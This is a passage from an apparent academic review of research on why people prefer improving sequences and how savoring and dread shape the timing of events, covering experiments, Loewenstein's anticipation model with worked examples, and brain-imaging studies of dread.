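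Duffy and Smith took more trouble than most researchers to prevent extrapolation. In one of their studies, 105 students chose among six patterns of pay over six years, all with the same total, numbered from 1 (flat) to 6 (the steepest rise). Duffy and Smith told the students that they would be either promoted or fired at the end, so their choice would not affect what they earned afterwards, and told them to ignore inflation. The average choice was 3.09 when the flat salary was $17,000 a year and 3.87 when it was $97,000.

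Many students chose a rising salary anyway, so extrapolation is probably not the only reason for the preference. The averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because none of the six options was a declining salary and a student who answered at random would have averaged 3.5. The increase from 3.09 to 3.87 is better evidence, because random answers would not depend on the size of the salary. Duffy and Smith found the same increase in all four of their studies, and no sign that diminishing marginal utility was responsible. A larger salary makes it easier to save, and also to live on the lower pay of the first year.

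Frederick and Loewenstein report that thoughts about contrast helped to explain the preference for improvement in the wage study and in Read and Powell's research. The reasons people give are useful evidence of what they expected when they chose, but can't show whether they were right. These reasons probably also leave out motives that few people would mention, such as wanting to finish the questionnaire.

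The wage study is therefore weak evidence of savoring. Beliefs about what a raise means, doubts about saving and expected contrast could together account for the 83 percent, even if nobody looked forward to the larger paychecks.

### Health and the expected course of events

Questions about health remove some of these complications, because nobody can save a painless day for later. In 2000, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman studied people's preferences between hypothetical sequences of headache pain. According to a review by Frederick and colleagues, the total pain was the same in each pair of sequences, but it gradually lessened in one and grew in the other. The sequences lasted from one hour to 20 years. At every length, between 82 and 92 percent of people preferred the pain to lessen.

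Either dread or extrapolation could explain this. A headache that has been getting worse for an hour will probably be worse in the next hour, regardless of what respondents are told. Frederick and Loewenstein make a similar point about people who hear that their health will decline for a year and then immediately return to normal. The similar percentages at all lengths also count somewhat against dread as the main reason, since an hour leaves little time for it. But the percentages measure how many people have a preference, not how strong it is, and each person may have felt much more strongly about the 20-year headache.

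People's expectations about how life usually goes also matter. In earlier research on whole lifetimes, Chapman found that people tended to want their income to rise with age and their health to decline, which is also what they expected to happen. A general taste for improvement would have favored rising health too. One interpretation is that people treat the normal course as the standard and distrust anything else. Another is that health is worth more to a young adult, who has decades of work and perhaps children ahead, than to someone of 85. This second reason has nothing to do with order, so a choice based on it doesn't show that the person likes decline.

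Duffy and Smith also found little evidence of a general preference for improvement. They asked students to choose how both their pay and their weekly working hours would change over six years. Students who wanted steeply rising pay were no more likely than others to want falling hours. Other studies conflict on whether such preferences carry over from one area of life to another. Until that is settled, someone's choice about wages is a poor guide to how they would want to schedule a course of medical treatment.

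### Expected and felt contrast

Of the motives for preferring an improving sequence, contrast is the most clearly open to error, because it depends on a forecast that researchers can check. Someone who puts the French dinner last so that it will taste better by comparison is wrong if it tastes the same in either position. A wish for fairness between present and future selves does not depend on such a forecast.

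Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, ran four experiments on this forecast. In one, participants ate two jellybeans in a row. They expected to enjoy the second more if the first had a worse flavor, but the first did not affect how much they enjoyed the second. Soon afterwards, they remembered this correctly, but they still predicted contrast effects for ice cream and songs.

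In another experiment, Novemsky and Ratner waited longer before asking people to look back, and people recalled a contrast they had not felt. The false memories disappeared when people focused on their enjoyment. These results suggest why experience doesn't correct the belief. People who remember feeling no contrast with jellybeans don't apply that lesson to other foods, and they may later forget it.

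Frederick and Loewenstein mention two music experiments that had similar results. In 1942, Williams played people ten short classical pieces and found that how much they liked each piece did not depend on the one before. Decades later, Ratner and colleagues found that people did not enjoy an average song more when it followed a song they liked less instead of one they liked more.

Other evidence suggests that contrast can be real. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow, in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation*, report that contrast is the usual result when people rate how much they like something after being given other items for comparison. When the expectation comes from a label or an advertisement, the usual result is assimilation, in which the rating moves toward what the person expected. So a disappointing dinner might make the next one seem better,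 and so might an enthusiastic review that raises expectations. Ratings are imperfect evidence of enjoyment, though, because someone who has just drunk something unpleasant may give the next drink a higher number without enjoying it any more.

There is also some evidence of contrast in pay. *The Impact of Wage Increases on Job Satisfaction* (2001) finds that current job satisfaction rises with wage increases as well as with the level of the wage. Some of this effect could come from the promotion or praise that often accompanies a raise. Still, last year's pay is an obvious comparison for this year's, whereas the previous jellybean is easy to forget while eating the next one.

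How far the jellybean result generalizes depends on the kind of event. It probably extends to brief pleasures spaced further apart, since an effect that is absent after a few seconds is unlikely to appear after a month. Frederick and Loewenstein find it hard to believe that anyone eating foie gras would compare it with a dinner at home 30 days earlier. They also cite research in which people planned varied snacks for widely spaced occasions, but chose less variety when reminded how long the intervals were. A similar reminder might persuade some people to have the French dinner first.

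We can infer much less from this result about conditions that last. A person who moves from a large apartment to a small one notices the difference every time they look for somewhere to put things. They may stop noticing after a year, but they are comparing the small apartment with a way of living they had grown used to, and an experiment with two jellybeans can't test that kind of comparison. It would be premature to dismiss a preference for rising income or improving health based on these experiments.

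A choice based on a wrong forecast of contrast may still be right for another reason. A student who delays the French dinner for the contrast may also enjoy looking forward to it. Researchers could check this simply by describing the jellybean experiment to students and asking them to choose again. Students who keep the same order probably have another reason for it, and those who switch have corrected their own mistake.

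### Choosing against one's own prediction

Hsee's 1999 dinner study shows that people don't always choose the sequence they expect to enjoy more. Although 68 percent of people expected the rising series to be the better experience, only 49 percent chose it over the falling one, which was worth 10 dollars more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent chose a series they didn't expect to enjoy more.

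Hsee, Zhang and colleagues later suggested in *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision* that people can be too "cold" when they decide, giving economic values and quantities more weight than they do when they predict how something will feel. On this account, some people in the dinner study chose the falling series for the extra 10 dollars, even though the money would only buy them food they expected to enjoy less.

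If their predictions were right, they were mistaken to turn down an improving sequence, which is the opposite of the error that the discounted utility model would lead one to look for. But the predictions may have relied on contrast. If the 50-dollar dinner is as good on the first night as on the last, the people who ignored their own forecast may have chosen correctly. The only way to find out whether the forecast or the choice was wrong about enjoyment is to serve the dinners and ask people how much they enjoyed them.

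The study probably applies best to decisions where one option has a visible advantage in price or quantity. People who schedule their own holidays rarely see a dollar value next to each date, so they may have less reason to choose something other than what they expect to enjoy.

### Three tests

Three comparisons separate most of the reasons for wanting improvement. The simplest, used in the dinner survey, is between an event alone and the same event in a sequence. The other event in the sequence should not be a second treat, because people might then choose to space the treats out, as they seem to have done with the lobster dinner.

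Researchers can also compare brief events with lasting ones. They might ask people whether they would rather have a better meal this month or next, and then whether they would rather have a better apartment this year or next. Adaptation takes time, so it should affect the answer about the apartment much more.

The hardest comparison to arrange is between events a person knows about in advance and events they don't, because people can't schedule their own surprises. But they can schedule a surprise for a friend. Suppose someone chooses the date of a friend's special dinner twice, once assuming the friend will hear about it today and once assuming the friend will hear only on the evening itself. Interest, contrast and the risk of cancellation are the same in both cases. If the person picks a later date when the friend knows in advance, that is good evidence that they value anticipation, at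 least for other people.

The table gives the prediction for someone who has only the reason named in each row. People often have several reasons, so their preference is more likely to weaken than disappear. The three tests also can't separate contrast from a liking for improvement itself when the events are brief and close together. Separating those requires asking people how much they expect to enjoy each order, then checking how much they do.

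| Reason for wanting the better event later | One event alone, with no sequence | Brief events instead of lasting ones | Event not known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoring, or dread of the worse event | Preference remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Contrast with the previous event | Weakens or disappears | Remains if the events are close together | Remains |
| Adaptation to a level | Disappears | Weakens or disappears | Remains |
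| Extrapolation of the trend | Disappears | Weakens, since separate events rarely suggest a trend | Remains |
| Self-control (money and things that can be stored) | Remains | No clear prediction | Remains |
| A more memorable ending | Reverses, since an early event leaves more time to remember it | Remains | Remains |
| Improvement for its own sake | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

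## Modelling savoring and dread

Savoring could explain why someone saves the French dinner for later, but so could most of the other motives in the last section. Researchers can test a model of savoring more rigorously if it also predicts which events people will put off, for how long, and how much the wait is worth to them. Loewenstein built such a model in 1987 by adding the utility of anticipation to ordinary discounting.

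### Adding anticipation to the formula

The model describes a single event that a person knows will happen. The event starts at date *T*, lasts for a time *L* and gives utility *u* at every moment while it lasts. Today is date 0. At any date *t* before the event, the person also gets utility from thinking about it:

$$A(t)=\alpha\int_T^{T+L}u\,e^{-\delta(s-t)}\,ds=\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\,u\left(1-e^{-\delta L}\right)e^{-\delta(T-t)}$$

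The integral adds up all the moments *s* of the event, giving less weight to those further away. *δ* (delta) is the rate at which anticipation fades with distance, so a person with a low *δ* savors or dreads things still a long way off. *α* (alpha) measures how vividly the person can imagine the event. Anticipation is stronger for longer and better events and grows faster and faster as the date approaches, as in the Jevonses' description of a holiday.

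The person then adds up the utility of the wait and of the event, discounting both at the same rate *r*, which is positive:

$$V(T)=\int_0^{T}A(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt+\int_T^{T+L}u\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Solving the two integrals gives

$$V(T)=u\left[\frac{\alpha\,(1-e^{-\delta L})}{\delta(\delta-r)}\left(e^{-rT}-e^{-\delta T}\right)+\frac{1-e^{-rL}}{r}\,e^{-rT}\right]$$

The first term represents savoring and the second represents the event itself. Loewenstein assumes that *δ* is larger than *r*, because most people save for retirement long before they savor or dread it.

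To find out whether the person should put the event off, differentiate *V* with respect to *T* and set *T* to zero. A short delay adds savoring but postpones the whole event. The delay is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\left(1-e^{-\delta L}\right)>1-e^{-rL}$$

When *L* is very small, the left side is approximately *αL* and the right side *rL*, so the condition for a brief event is *α* > *r*. People should put off a brief pleasure if they can imagine it vividly enough to outweigh their impatience.

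### A dinner in a week's time

Suppose that a dinner is worth 100 units of utility if it happens today. Let *r* be 0.01 a day, *δ* 0.2 and *α* 0.05. Since 0.05 is larger than 0.01, the diner should wait. For a brief event, the general formula simplifies to

$$\frac{V(T)}{V(0)}=e^{-rT}+\frac{\alpha}{\delta-r}\left(e^{-rT}-e^{-\delta T}\right)$$

and its value is highest when

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta-r}\,\ln\frac{\alpha\delta}{r(\alpha+\delta-r)}=\frac{\ln 4.17}{0.19}\approx 7.5\text{ days}$$

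The last column of the table shows the discount rate that an observer would calculate from the total if they didn't know about savoring.

| Delay | Dinner itself | Savoring | Total value today | Apparent discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 3 days | 97.0 | 11.1 | 108.1 | −2.6% |
| 7.5 days | 92.8 | 18.5 | 111.3 | −1.4% |
| 23 days | 79.5 | 20.6 | 100.1 | about 0 |
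| 60 days | 54.9 | 14.4 | 69.3 | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.9% |

The diner's real discount rate is always 1 percent a day. The observer estimates a negative rate for the short delays and comes close to the real rate only when the delay reaches a year. Loewenstein likewise concludes that savoring and dread distort short-term estimates of discount rates more than long-term ones. He uses the word "devaluing" for the change in an event's value as it moves further away, to distinguish it from the discounting of utility.

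The best delay depends on the event as well as the person. More vivid events are worth waiting longer for. If anticipation faded by 5 percent a day instead of 20, the best delay would be about 25 days.

The longer a pleasant event lasts, the less a person gains by delaying it. With the rates in the example, a person should defer a treat that lasts up to about four weeks but start a longer one at once. Most of the savoring comes from the first few days of the event, because the later days are too distant to produce much anticipation, whereas a delay postpones every day. Loewenstein therefore expects people to defer pleasures that are short and intense.

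For unpleasant events, the numbers in the table measure disutility instead of utility. If a dental appointment has to take place within the next 23 days, going today is the least bad option. If the patient can put it off for 60 days, its disutility falls from 100 to 69.3, so postponing is better. The model therefore reproduces the way people put off the dentist until the reminder card arrives and then hurry to go. It also implies that nobody will rush into a permanent harm, such as the loss of a leg, to get it over with.

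### The kiss and the electric shock

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid five outcomes at different delays. The outcomes were gaining 4 dollars, losing 4 dollars, losing 1,000 dollars, a kiss from a movie star of their choice and a non-lethal electric shock. He divided each student's answers by what that student would pay to obtain or avoid the same outcome if it were immediate, then averaged the results.

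| Delay | Obtain the kiss | Avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | about 1.0 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The money amounts lost value with delay in the usual way. The kiss was worth most when delayed by three days, and the shock was worst when delayed by ten years. Neither result is possible in the discounted utility model with a positive discount rate.

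Loewenstein chose the kiss because it is brief and easy to imagine, and because two other explanations for delaying a pleasure hardly apply to it. People sometimes delay a pleasure to prepare for it, as when they fast before a feast, but preparing for a kiss should not take three days. People may also save things that will be scarce later, such as raspberries in winter, but a movie star's kiss is as scarce now as it will be in three days.

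The standard error of the kiss average at three days is 0.487, so the survey can't establish that three days is better than one. A few students could also have raised the average a lot. Someone who would pay 1 dollar for a kiss now and 10 dollars for one on Thursday has a ratio of 10, which adds 0.3 to the average of 30 people. The averages at 3 and 24 hours are each about two standard errors above 1, which is moderate evidence that students welcomed some delay.

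The shock causes a different problem for the model, because its average was still rising after a year, while the average for the kiss had peaked by then. Differences in vividness can't explain this, because the kiss gained value much faster at first and so must have had the higher *α*, which in the model makes the peak later. If the same people had the same *r* for both events, their dread of the shock must have faded far more slowly than their excitement about the kiss. Loewenstein describes *δ* as a measure of a person's preoccupation with the future, but these answers suggest that it also depends on the event.

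The kisses and shocks were hypothetical. Loewenstein points to earlier experiments in which people facing real shocks gave similar results, and to one in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. He meant his hamster-cage question to be closer to ordinary economic life. The average wage people asked for was 23 percent higher when the job was a year away, the same increase as in the amount they would pay to avoid the shock at that delay. The standard errors of the two average wages were 3.1 and 3.8 dollars, so the averages alone are not decisive. The stronger evidence is that almost nobody asked for less to do the job later.

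### Why people keep putting things off

Suppose the diner books a table for 7.5 days from now. When the evening comes, the pleasure of waiting is in the past and can't affect the next choice. Eating tonight is worth 100 units, and eating in another 7.5 days is worth 111.3. The diner chose to wait the first time because of these same values, so they should move the booking, and do so again when the new date arrives.

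Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency. People plan to enjoy something but then keep saving it, whereas in the more familiar kind of time inconsistency, which the economist Robert Strotz analyzed in the 1950s, they plan to wait and then give in to temptation. Loewenstein's examples include children who save Hallowe'en candy, adults who save bottles of wine, and adults who say they desperately need a vacation but keep accumulating vacation days.

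In the model, a diner who believes each new booking gets 18.5 units of savoring from each wait, and an endless series of such waits is worth more than 250 units today. That is over twice the value of having the dinner on the best date. The result is strange because the diner never eats anything, and all the pleasure depends on a belief that is false every time.

In practice, the belief is hard to sustain. Someone who has moved a booking once may doubt that they will keep the next one, and they can't savor a dinner they don't expect to have. Loewenstein argues that this gives people a reason to stick to the original plan. Breaking it could also spoil their savoring of other things by making them less confident in their own plans. Reservations and arrangements with friends also make it awkward to change the date. Repeated postponement should therefore occur mostly with things that have no fixed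 date and involve nobody else, such as candy and wine.

Dread can also make plans unstable. When the patient books the dentist for 60 days ahead, the plan is a good one. But once fewer than about 23 days remain, going immediately would be better than keeping the appointment, and postponing by another 60 days would be better still. So the patient will call to come in early or to cancel, depending on which the dentist allows.

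### Sequences and separability

To apply the model to several events, Loewenstein adds up the utility of consumption and anticipation in each period and assumes that each further increase within the same period adds less value. This breaks separability, because an event in one period affects how much value another event adds.

Economists make a similar assumption about risk, where it is better justified. Suppose two bets pay the same amount if it rains. That amount shouldn't affect which bet a person prefers, because if it rains the choice makes no difference, and if it stays dry they never receive it. Loewenstein points out that this argument doesn't carry over to time. Only one kind of weather occurs, but the person lives through every weekend, and what happens on one can change how much they enjoy another.

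The French and lobster dinners show such an interaction. Most of the Yale students put the French dinner on the second of three weekends, but fewer than half did when the third weekend included lobster. At least 14 of the 37 must therefore have changed their preferred weekend because of a dinner that was the same in both options.

In Loewenstein's account, the students look forward to the lobster more in the second week than in the first. The second week is already pleasant, so the French dinner adds more in the first. Loewenstein and Prelec later proposed a formula that doesn't mention feelings of anticipation during each period. They value a sequence of *n* periods as

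$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_t+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t+\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{n}|d_t|,\qquad d_t=\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i$$

The term *d*ₜ compares the utility a person has had by period *t* with what they would have had if the same total had come in equal amounts. It is positive when more than an even share is still to come. The sum of these terms measures improvement, so a person with a positive *β* likes sequences that get better. The sum of their absolute values measures how unevenly the sequence spreads its utility, so a person with a negative *σ* likes an even spread.

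Loewenstein and Prelec give dinner at home a utility of 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. In the first sequence below, spreading the utility evenly would give the person one third of a unit after one weekend, but they have already had a full unit, so *d*₁ is −2/3. The last term, *d*₃, is always zero.

| Three weekends | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −2/3 | −1/3 | 1 − *β* + *σ* |
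| Home, French, home | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 + 2*σ*/3 |
| French, home, lobster | 0 | 1 | 3 + *β* + *σ* |
| Home, French, lobster | 1 | 1 | 3 + 2*β* + 2*σ* |

Someone who delays the French dinner when there is no lobster must have *β* > *σ*/3. If the same person has the French dinner first when there is lobster, 3 + *β* + *σ* must be greater than 3 + 2*β* + 2*σ*, so *β* + *σ* must be negative. Both conditions hold when

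$$\frac{\sigma}{3}<\beta<-\sigma$$

so the formula can accommodate the reversal if *σ* is negative.

However, Loewenstein and Prelec expected people to dislike having the best behind them more than they like having it ahead, just as people dislike losses more than they like gains. In the formula, this means *β* > −*σ* > 0, which makes *β* + *σ* positive. People who fit this prediction would choose the second weekend for the French dinner in both questions, whatever the value of the lobster dinner. The condition is even harder to meet in the version with five weekends, where *β* must be smaller than −0.6*σ*.

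Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that once the lobster makes the whole sequence an improving one, people feel free to indulge early. But someone who dislikes decline and is indifferent to improvement has *β* = −*σ*, and so is indifferent between the two lobster sequences. Something else, perhaps impatience, must make them prefer an early French dinner. The basic formula leaves out impatience, but a more general version includes discounting and can produce the reversal even in people who fit the prediction, if they discount the second weekend enough.

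### Rating thirty orders of five weekends

Loewenstein and Prelec tested the basic formula by asking 52 museum visitors to rate 30 orders of the same five weekends. One weekend was very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring. Estimates for each visitor showed that 40 of the 52 liked improvement and 35 liked an even spread. The predicted pattern, *β* > −*σ* > 0, fitted 22 visitors, compared with the six or seven expected by chance. The average *β* was 0.28 and the average *σ* was −0.13. Their sum is positive, so a visitor with average parameters would not show the reversal found with the dinners.

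The formula still described the ratings better than the discounted utility model did. With the value of a moderately enjoyable weekend fixed halfway between the other two, the average correlation between the formula's predictions and the actual ratings was 0.52. For the discounted utility model, it was 0.38 when the discount rate could be negative and 0.08 when it could not.

If 0, 1 and 2 stand for the three kinds of weekend, the visitors' favorite order was 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, which they rated 7.32 out of 10 on average. They gave the order that improved most steadily, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, an average of 6.11. The formula predicted 5.96 for the first and 6.14 for the second. It overrated every order with two boring weekends in a row, so how people felt about a weekend seems to depend on its neighbors in a way the formula leaves out. They liked to finish with the best weekend, but they also wanted some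 enjoyable weekends before it.

Loewenstein and Prelec tested separability directly in a second study, with 57 visitors. They compared sequences that differed in only one weekend, which was either boring or very enjoyable. If separability held, changing that weekend in the same way in every sequence would leave their ranking the same. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the ranking moved in the direction that a taste for even spreading predicts, including 13 of the 14 statistically significant changes. A model that values each weekend separately can't reproduce these changes, whatever discount rates it uses.

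These ratings show the direction of people's preferences about order, but not how much enjoyment they would give up to get the order they like, because all the orders in the first study contained the same five weekends, and in the second study the visitors rated the better and worse sets on separate scales.

### Anticipation under uncertainty

Unlike the diner and the dental patient, people waiting for a medical result don't know what is coming, and what they feel depends on how likely they think each outcome is. In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory to include what people feel before they learn the outcome.

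This changes the value of information. In the standard theory, a free test that can't affect any decision is worth nothing. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, gives the example of an incurable disease that would begin in ten years. Let *p* be the probability that the person believes they are healthy. In one simple version, the value of living with that belief, including the eventual outcome, is

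$$K(p)=c\,p^2+(1-c)\,p$$

where the sign of *c* determines whether the person wants to know. Suppose that a test is equally likely to raise or lower *p* by an amount *s*. Averaging the two possible results shows that the test changes the person's expected utility by *cs*². If *c* is positive, they want the most informative test available. If it is negative, they would rather not know.

For example, a person with *c* = −0.3 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they are healthy. Without the test, *K* is 0.672. A test would move the probability to either 90 or 30 percent, where *K* is 0.927 or 0.363, an average of 0.645. Good news would raise *K* less than bad news would lower it, so the person refuses the test even though it is free. Caplin describes such people as able to live with average beliefs but not with a bad truth. If the result could help them get treatment or plan their lives,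 those benefits might outweigh the loss of hope.

Caplin and Leahy, like Loewenstein, find that anticipation can make people inconsistent over time. A plan may appeal to people partly because it is pleasant to look forward to, but that reason for carrying it out is gone by the time they have to act. Caplin and Leahy also use an investment example to show how anticipation might affect asset prices. Caplin later asks whether the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safer assets, is partly compensation for living with uncertainty. Aversion to the financial risk itself could also contribute to the premium.

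### Making the future more vivid

Vividness can't be observed directly, but people often try to change it. Loewenstein describes school districts that tried to show teenagers how violent a car crash is by putting them in a wheeled chair, sending it down a ramp and stopping it abruptly at 5 miles an hour. The students presumably already knew that crashes were dangerous, so the ride served more to make them feel the danger than to inform them of it. An advertisement for a retirement plan did something similar by showing a young couple growing old in increasing poverty.

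He also uses vividness to explain why discount rates estimated from one kind of purchase may not apply to others. An efficient air conditioner costs more to buy but saves electricity. Buyers pay the price all at once, while the savings are spread over many monthly bills that also cover other appliances. They may neglect those savings because they are hard to picture, even if they don't generally discount the future heavily.

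Making a threat more vivid can discourage people from taking precautions against it. In a model that Caplin presents, fear is the product of the danger and the attention a person pays to it. Taking a precaution reduces the danger but also brings it to mind. Suppose the precaution increases attention by half. If it reduces the chance of illness from 10 to 2 percent, fear falls from 10 units to 1.5 × 2, or 3. If it reduces the chance only to 8 percent, fear rises to 1.5 × 8, or 12. In the second case, a more frightening message makes the precaution even less attractive, although taking it would still make the person safer. This gives campaigns a reason to present an effective remedy along with the danger.

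### A constant cost of dread

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use a simpler model of dread as part of a general theory of when to act and when to wait. A person faces a loss of fixed size and pays a constant cost for every day spent waiting for it. If the daily cost is a fraction *κ* (kappa) of the loss and the discount rate is *r*, the total cost of a loss at date *T*, relative to taking it now, is

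$$\frac{\text{cost at }T}{\text{cost now}}=e^{-rT}+\frac{\kappa}{r}\left(1-e^{-rT}\right)$$

For short delays, the cost changes at the rate *κ* − *r*. If *κ* is larger than *r*, every delay raises the cost, so the person should take the loss immediately. If *κ* is smaller, waiting is better, but dread offsets part of the benefit. With *r* at 0.05 and *κ* at 0.025, the cost never falls below half its original size, however long the delay. Tannira and Bettencourt use this effect of dread to explain why people seem to discount losses less steeply than gains. Their explanation requires dread of losses to be stronger than savoring of gains, since savoring would reduce the apparent discounting of gains in the same way.

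This is Loewenstein's model for a brief event with *κ* in place of *α* and *δ* set to zero, which makes dread as strong a year before the event as on the day before. His assumption that *δ* is larger than *r* rules this case out. With constant dread, it is best either to take the loss now or to put it off for as long as possible, never to choose a date in between. This model also can't describe a person who hurries to the dentist when the latest possible date is next week but postpones when it is in two months. For pleasures, strong constant savoring would make it best to wait forever, so the model doesn't fit the kiss.

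The simpler model fits the shock better. A discount rate of about 30 percent a year and a dread cost of about 57 percent reproduce the survey averages at both one year and ten years. Fitting two parameters to two numbers is a weak test, but it shows that this model can be adequate when dread lasts for years.

### What choices cannot identify

You can't work out how much someone savors an event from their preferred date alone. If *δ* is 0.2, the diner with a discount rate of 1 percent a day and an *α* of 0.05 wants to wait 7.5 days, and so does a diner with a discount rate of 2 percent and an *α* of about 0.113. The second diner is twice as impatient but enjoys waiting more than twice as much, so an assistant that saw only their bookings couldn't tell the two apart.

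Prices would help distinguish the two diners, because a dinner on the best date is worth 11 percent more than a dinner tonight to the first and 26 percent more to the second. If the model is right, prices at several delays can in principle separate all three parameters. The change in price over the first few hours shows how far *α* exceeds *r*, the change between very long delays shows *r*, and the height of the curve then gives *δ*. This would require far more precise answers than the 30 students gave, and a way of getting prices that doesn't itself change the preference.

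Even perfect prices wouldn't show that savoring was the reason for waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that a slowdown in a reward's growth has the same effect on choice as an increase in the discount rate. Similarly, a reward that improves while a person waits can look like one they savor. Someone who leaves a bottle of wine in the cellar may enjoy thinking about it, or may just believe it will taste better next year. Asking about an event that can't improve, such as the kiss, removes this ambiguity.

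Choices also depend on the feelings people expect, which may differ from the feelings they have. Suppose one patient expects three weeks of dread before an operation and feels it, while another expects the same dread but forgets about the operation until the night before. Both would pay the same amount to have it sooner. A third patient who feels twice as much dread as the first, but gives it half the weight when deciding, would also make the same choice. The same *α* therefore fits all three patients' choices, even though they feel different amounts of dread.

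Caplin suggests that researchers could supplement data on choices with other evidence, such as people's reports of their feelings, physiological measurements and records of how they spend their time. He says such data are challenging to use because researchers first have to decide which states of mind matter, what produces them and how to measure them.

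## Measuring whether dread and savoring are felt

Some researchers use "dread" to mean an unpleasant feeling before a bad event, while others use it to mean a tendency to choose the bad event sooner. In *Social discounting of pain*, Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked 67 people about the timing of hypothetical painful treatments and found a strong preference for immediate pain. They called this preference dread but stayed "agnostic to the underlying process," noting that the dread term in their formula could stand for any disadvantage of waiting.

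This definition is good enough to predict choices, but it leaves open whether people feel dread or savoring while they wait. Answering that requires evidence collected during the wait, such as brain scans, physiological measurements or people's reports of how they feel.

### Waiting for a shock

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks. Given a choice, some people, whom Berns and colleagues called extreme dreaders, took a stronger shock to avoid waiting. Even when there was no choice to make, activity in the rear parts of the pain matrix, a network of brain regions that respond to pain, rose more steeply in extreme dreaders than in mild ones as they waited.

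Brain activity during the wait is better evidence of a feeling than the choices alone, because people who are only waiting have no decision to justify. Those who gave up the most to avoid the wait also reacted to it differently. But activity in a region that responds to pain is not itself pain, and someone who concentrates on the spot where the shock will land might show similar activity without much distress.

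Other experiments asked people directly how they felt. In *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, participants waited for a shock paired with an unpleasant photograph and a matching sound, such as a scream. Sometimes an 18.75-second countdown showed exactly when the shock would come. At other times, the numbers appeared in random order and the wait lasted from 8.75 to 30 seconds. People reported more fear and anxiety than when they were waiting for something harmless, especially when they didn't know the timing.

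Uncertainty about whether the shock will come also seems to affect dread. In *Dread of uncertain pain*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017) showed people one cue that always led to a shock and another that led to a shock half the time. People reported more anxiety about the second cue. If dread were proportional to the chance of pain, the second cue would have caused about half as much.

So people do find some waits for pain unpleasant, but these waits lasted seconds, in a laboratory with little else to think about. Someone with an operation in three weeks will spend most of that time thinking about other things. And part of what a patient gains by booking the dentist early may be a definite date, which a later appointment would also give them.

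### How dread grows with delay

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) studied somewhat longer waits, of up to about 15 minutes. They asked 35 people to choose between different numbers of real shocks at different times, and later gave them what they had chosen. The later option had more shocks as often as it had fewer, so someone who didn't care about timing would have chosen it half the time. After excluding two people who didn't mind the shocks, they found that the other 33 chose the later option only 29 percent of the time. These participants accepted the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices, and eight of them always chose the sooner shocks, however many there were.

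The preference for sooner pain became stronger as the gap between the options grew, but it leveled off at the longest gaps. Story and colleagues compared several formulas for dread. The one that fit the choices best had dread growing exponentially as the pain approached, as in Loewenstein's 1987 model, rather than every moment of waiting being equally bad. This formula also fit best when 30 people chose dates for an imaginary dental appointment up to about eight months away.

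If every day of waiting were equally bad, doubling the wait would double the total dread, but if most of the dread comes near the end, extra weeks at the beginning add little. Experiments cited by Story and colleagues fit the second pattern. When people knew when a shock was coming, their heart rate and sweating rose roughly exponentially just before it.

People differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Story and colleagues set aside the eight participants who always chose sooner shocks and classified the other 25. Of these, twelve preferred sooner pain, four preferred later pain and seven ignored the timing. The other two preferred sooner pain when the gap was short and later pain when it was long. For the dental appointment, 15 preferred sooner pain, three preferred later pain and 12 showed no clear preference.

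Wording also affected people's choices. Story and colleagues described the same shocks either as an increase from a low expected rate or as a reduction from a high one. People chose sooner pain 74 percent of the time with the first description and 67 percent with the second. These choices fit two explanations. With the second description, thinking about relief may have made the wait less unpleasant, in which case people were responding sensibly to a change in how they felt. Or the description may have changed only how they read the question, in which case the difference is another effect of the elicitation method.

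It also seems unlikely that participants felt a separate dread for each shock. Every choice led straight to a painful outcome that depended on earlier choices, so people always had many shocks ahead of them. Some may have just followed a rule, such as getting the worst over with. The formula describes how choices changed with delay. The bodily measurements make it plausible that the formula also describes feeling, but they don't show how much any one participant suffered.

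### Costs of waiting other than fear

Sun, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Pain Now or Later*, describe research by Harris, published in 2012 as *Feelings of Dread and Intertemporal Choice*, in which many people wanted to get social rejection, embarrassment and pain over with, but not losses of money or property. Sun and colleagues object that Harris inferred dread from these choices without direct evidence of it.

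In one study, researchers asked 77 Chinese undergraduates to imagine needing a painful operation that would work equally well whenever they had it. The students chose whether to have it immediately or after two hours, a day, a week or a month, and gave their reasons. Seventy-four percent chose to have it within a day. Of the reasons those students gave, 40 percent concerned anxiety and stress, and 9 percent concerned being distracted from other things. Another 32 percent concerned getting rid of the disease, even though the students knew it would not get worse.

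Fewer than 4 percent chose to wait a week, so at least 17 of the 20 students who didn't want the operation within a day chose to wait a month. The jurors who allocated headaches were similarly split between the earliest and latest years. Seventy percent of the reasons given by the students who delayed were about preparing themselves and their families, and only 14 percent were about avoiding the pain. Someone who delays an operation may therefore dread it as much as someone who hurries, but have more to arrange first.

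In a second study, 75 students imagined that an exam due the next day might move to three days later. Two thirds didn't want the delay. Of their reasons, 26 percent concerned distraction, 21 percent anxiety, and 29 percent what might change in the meantime, such as forgetting what they had studied.

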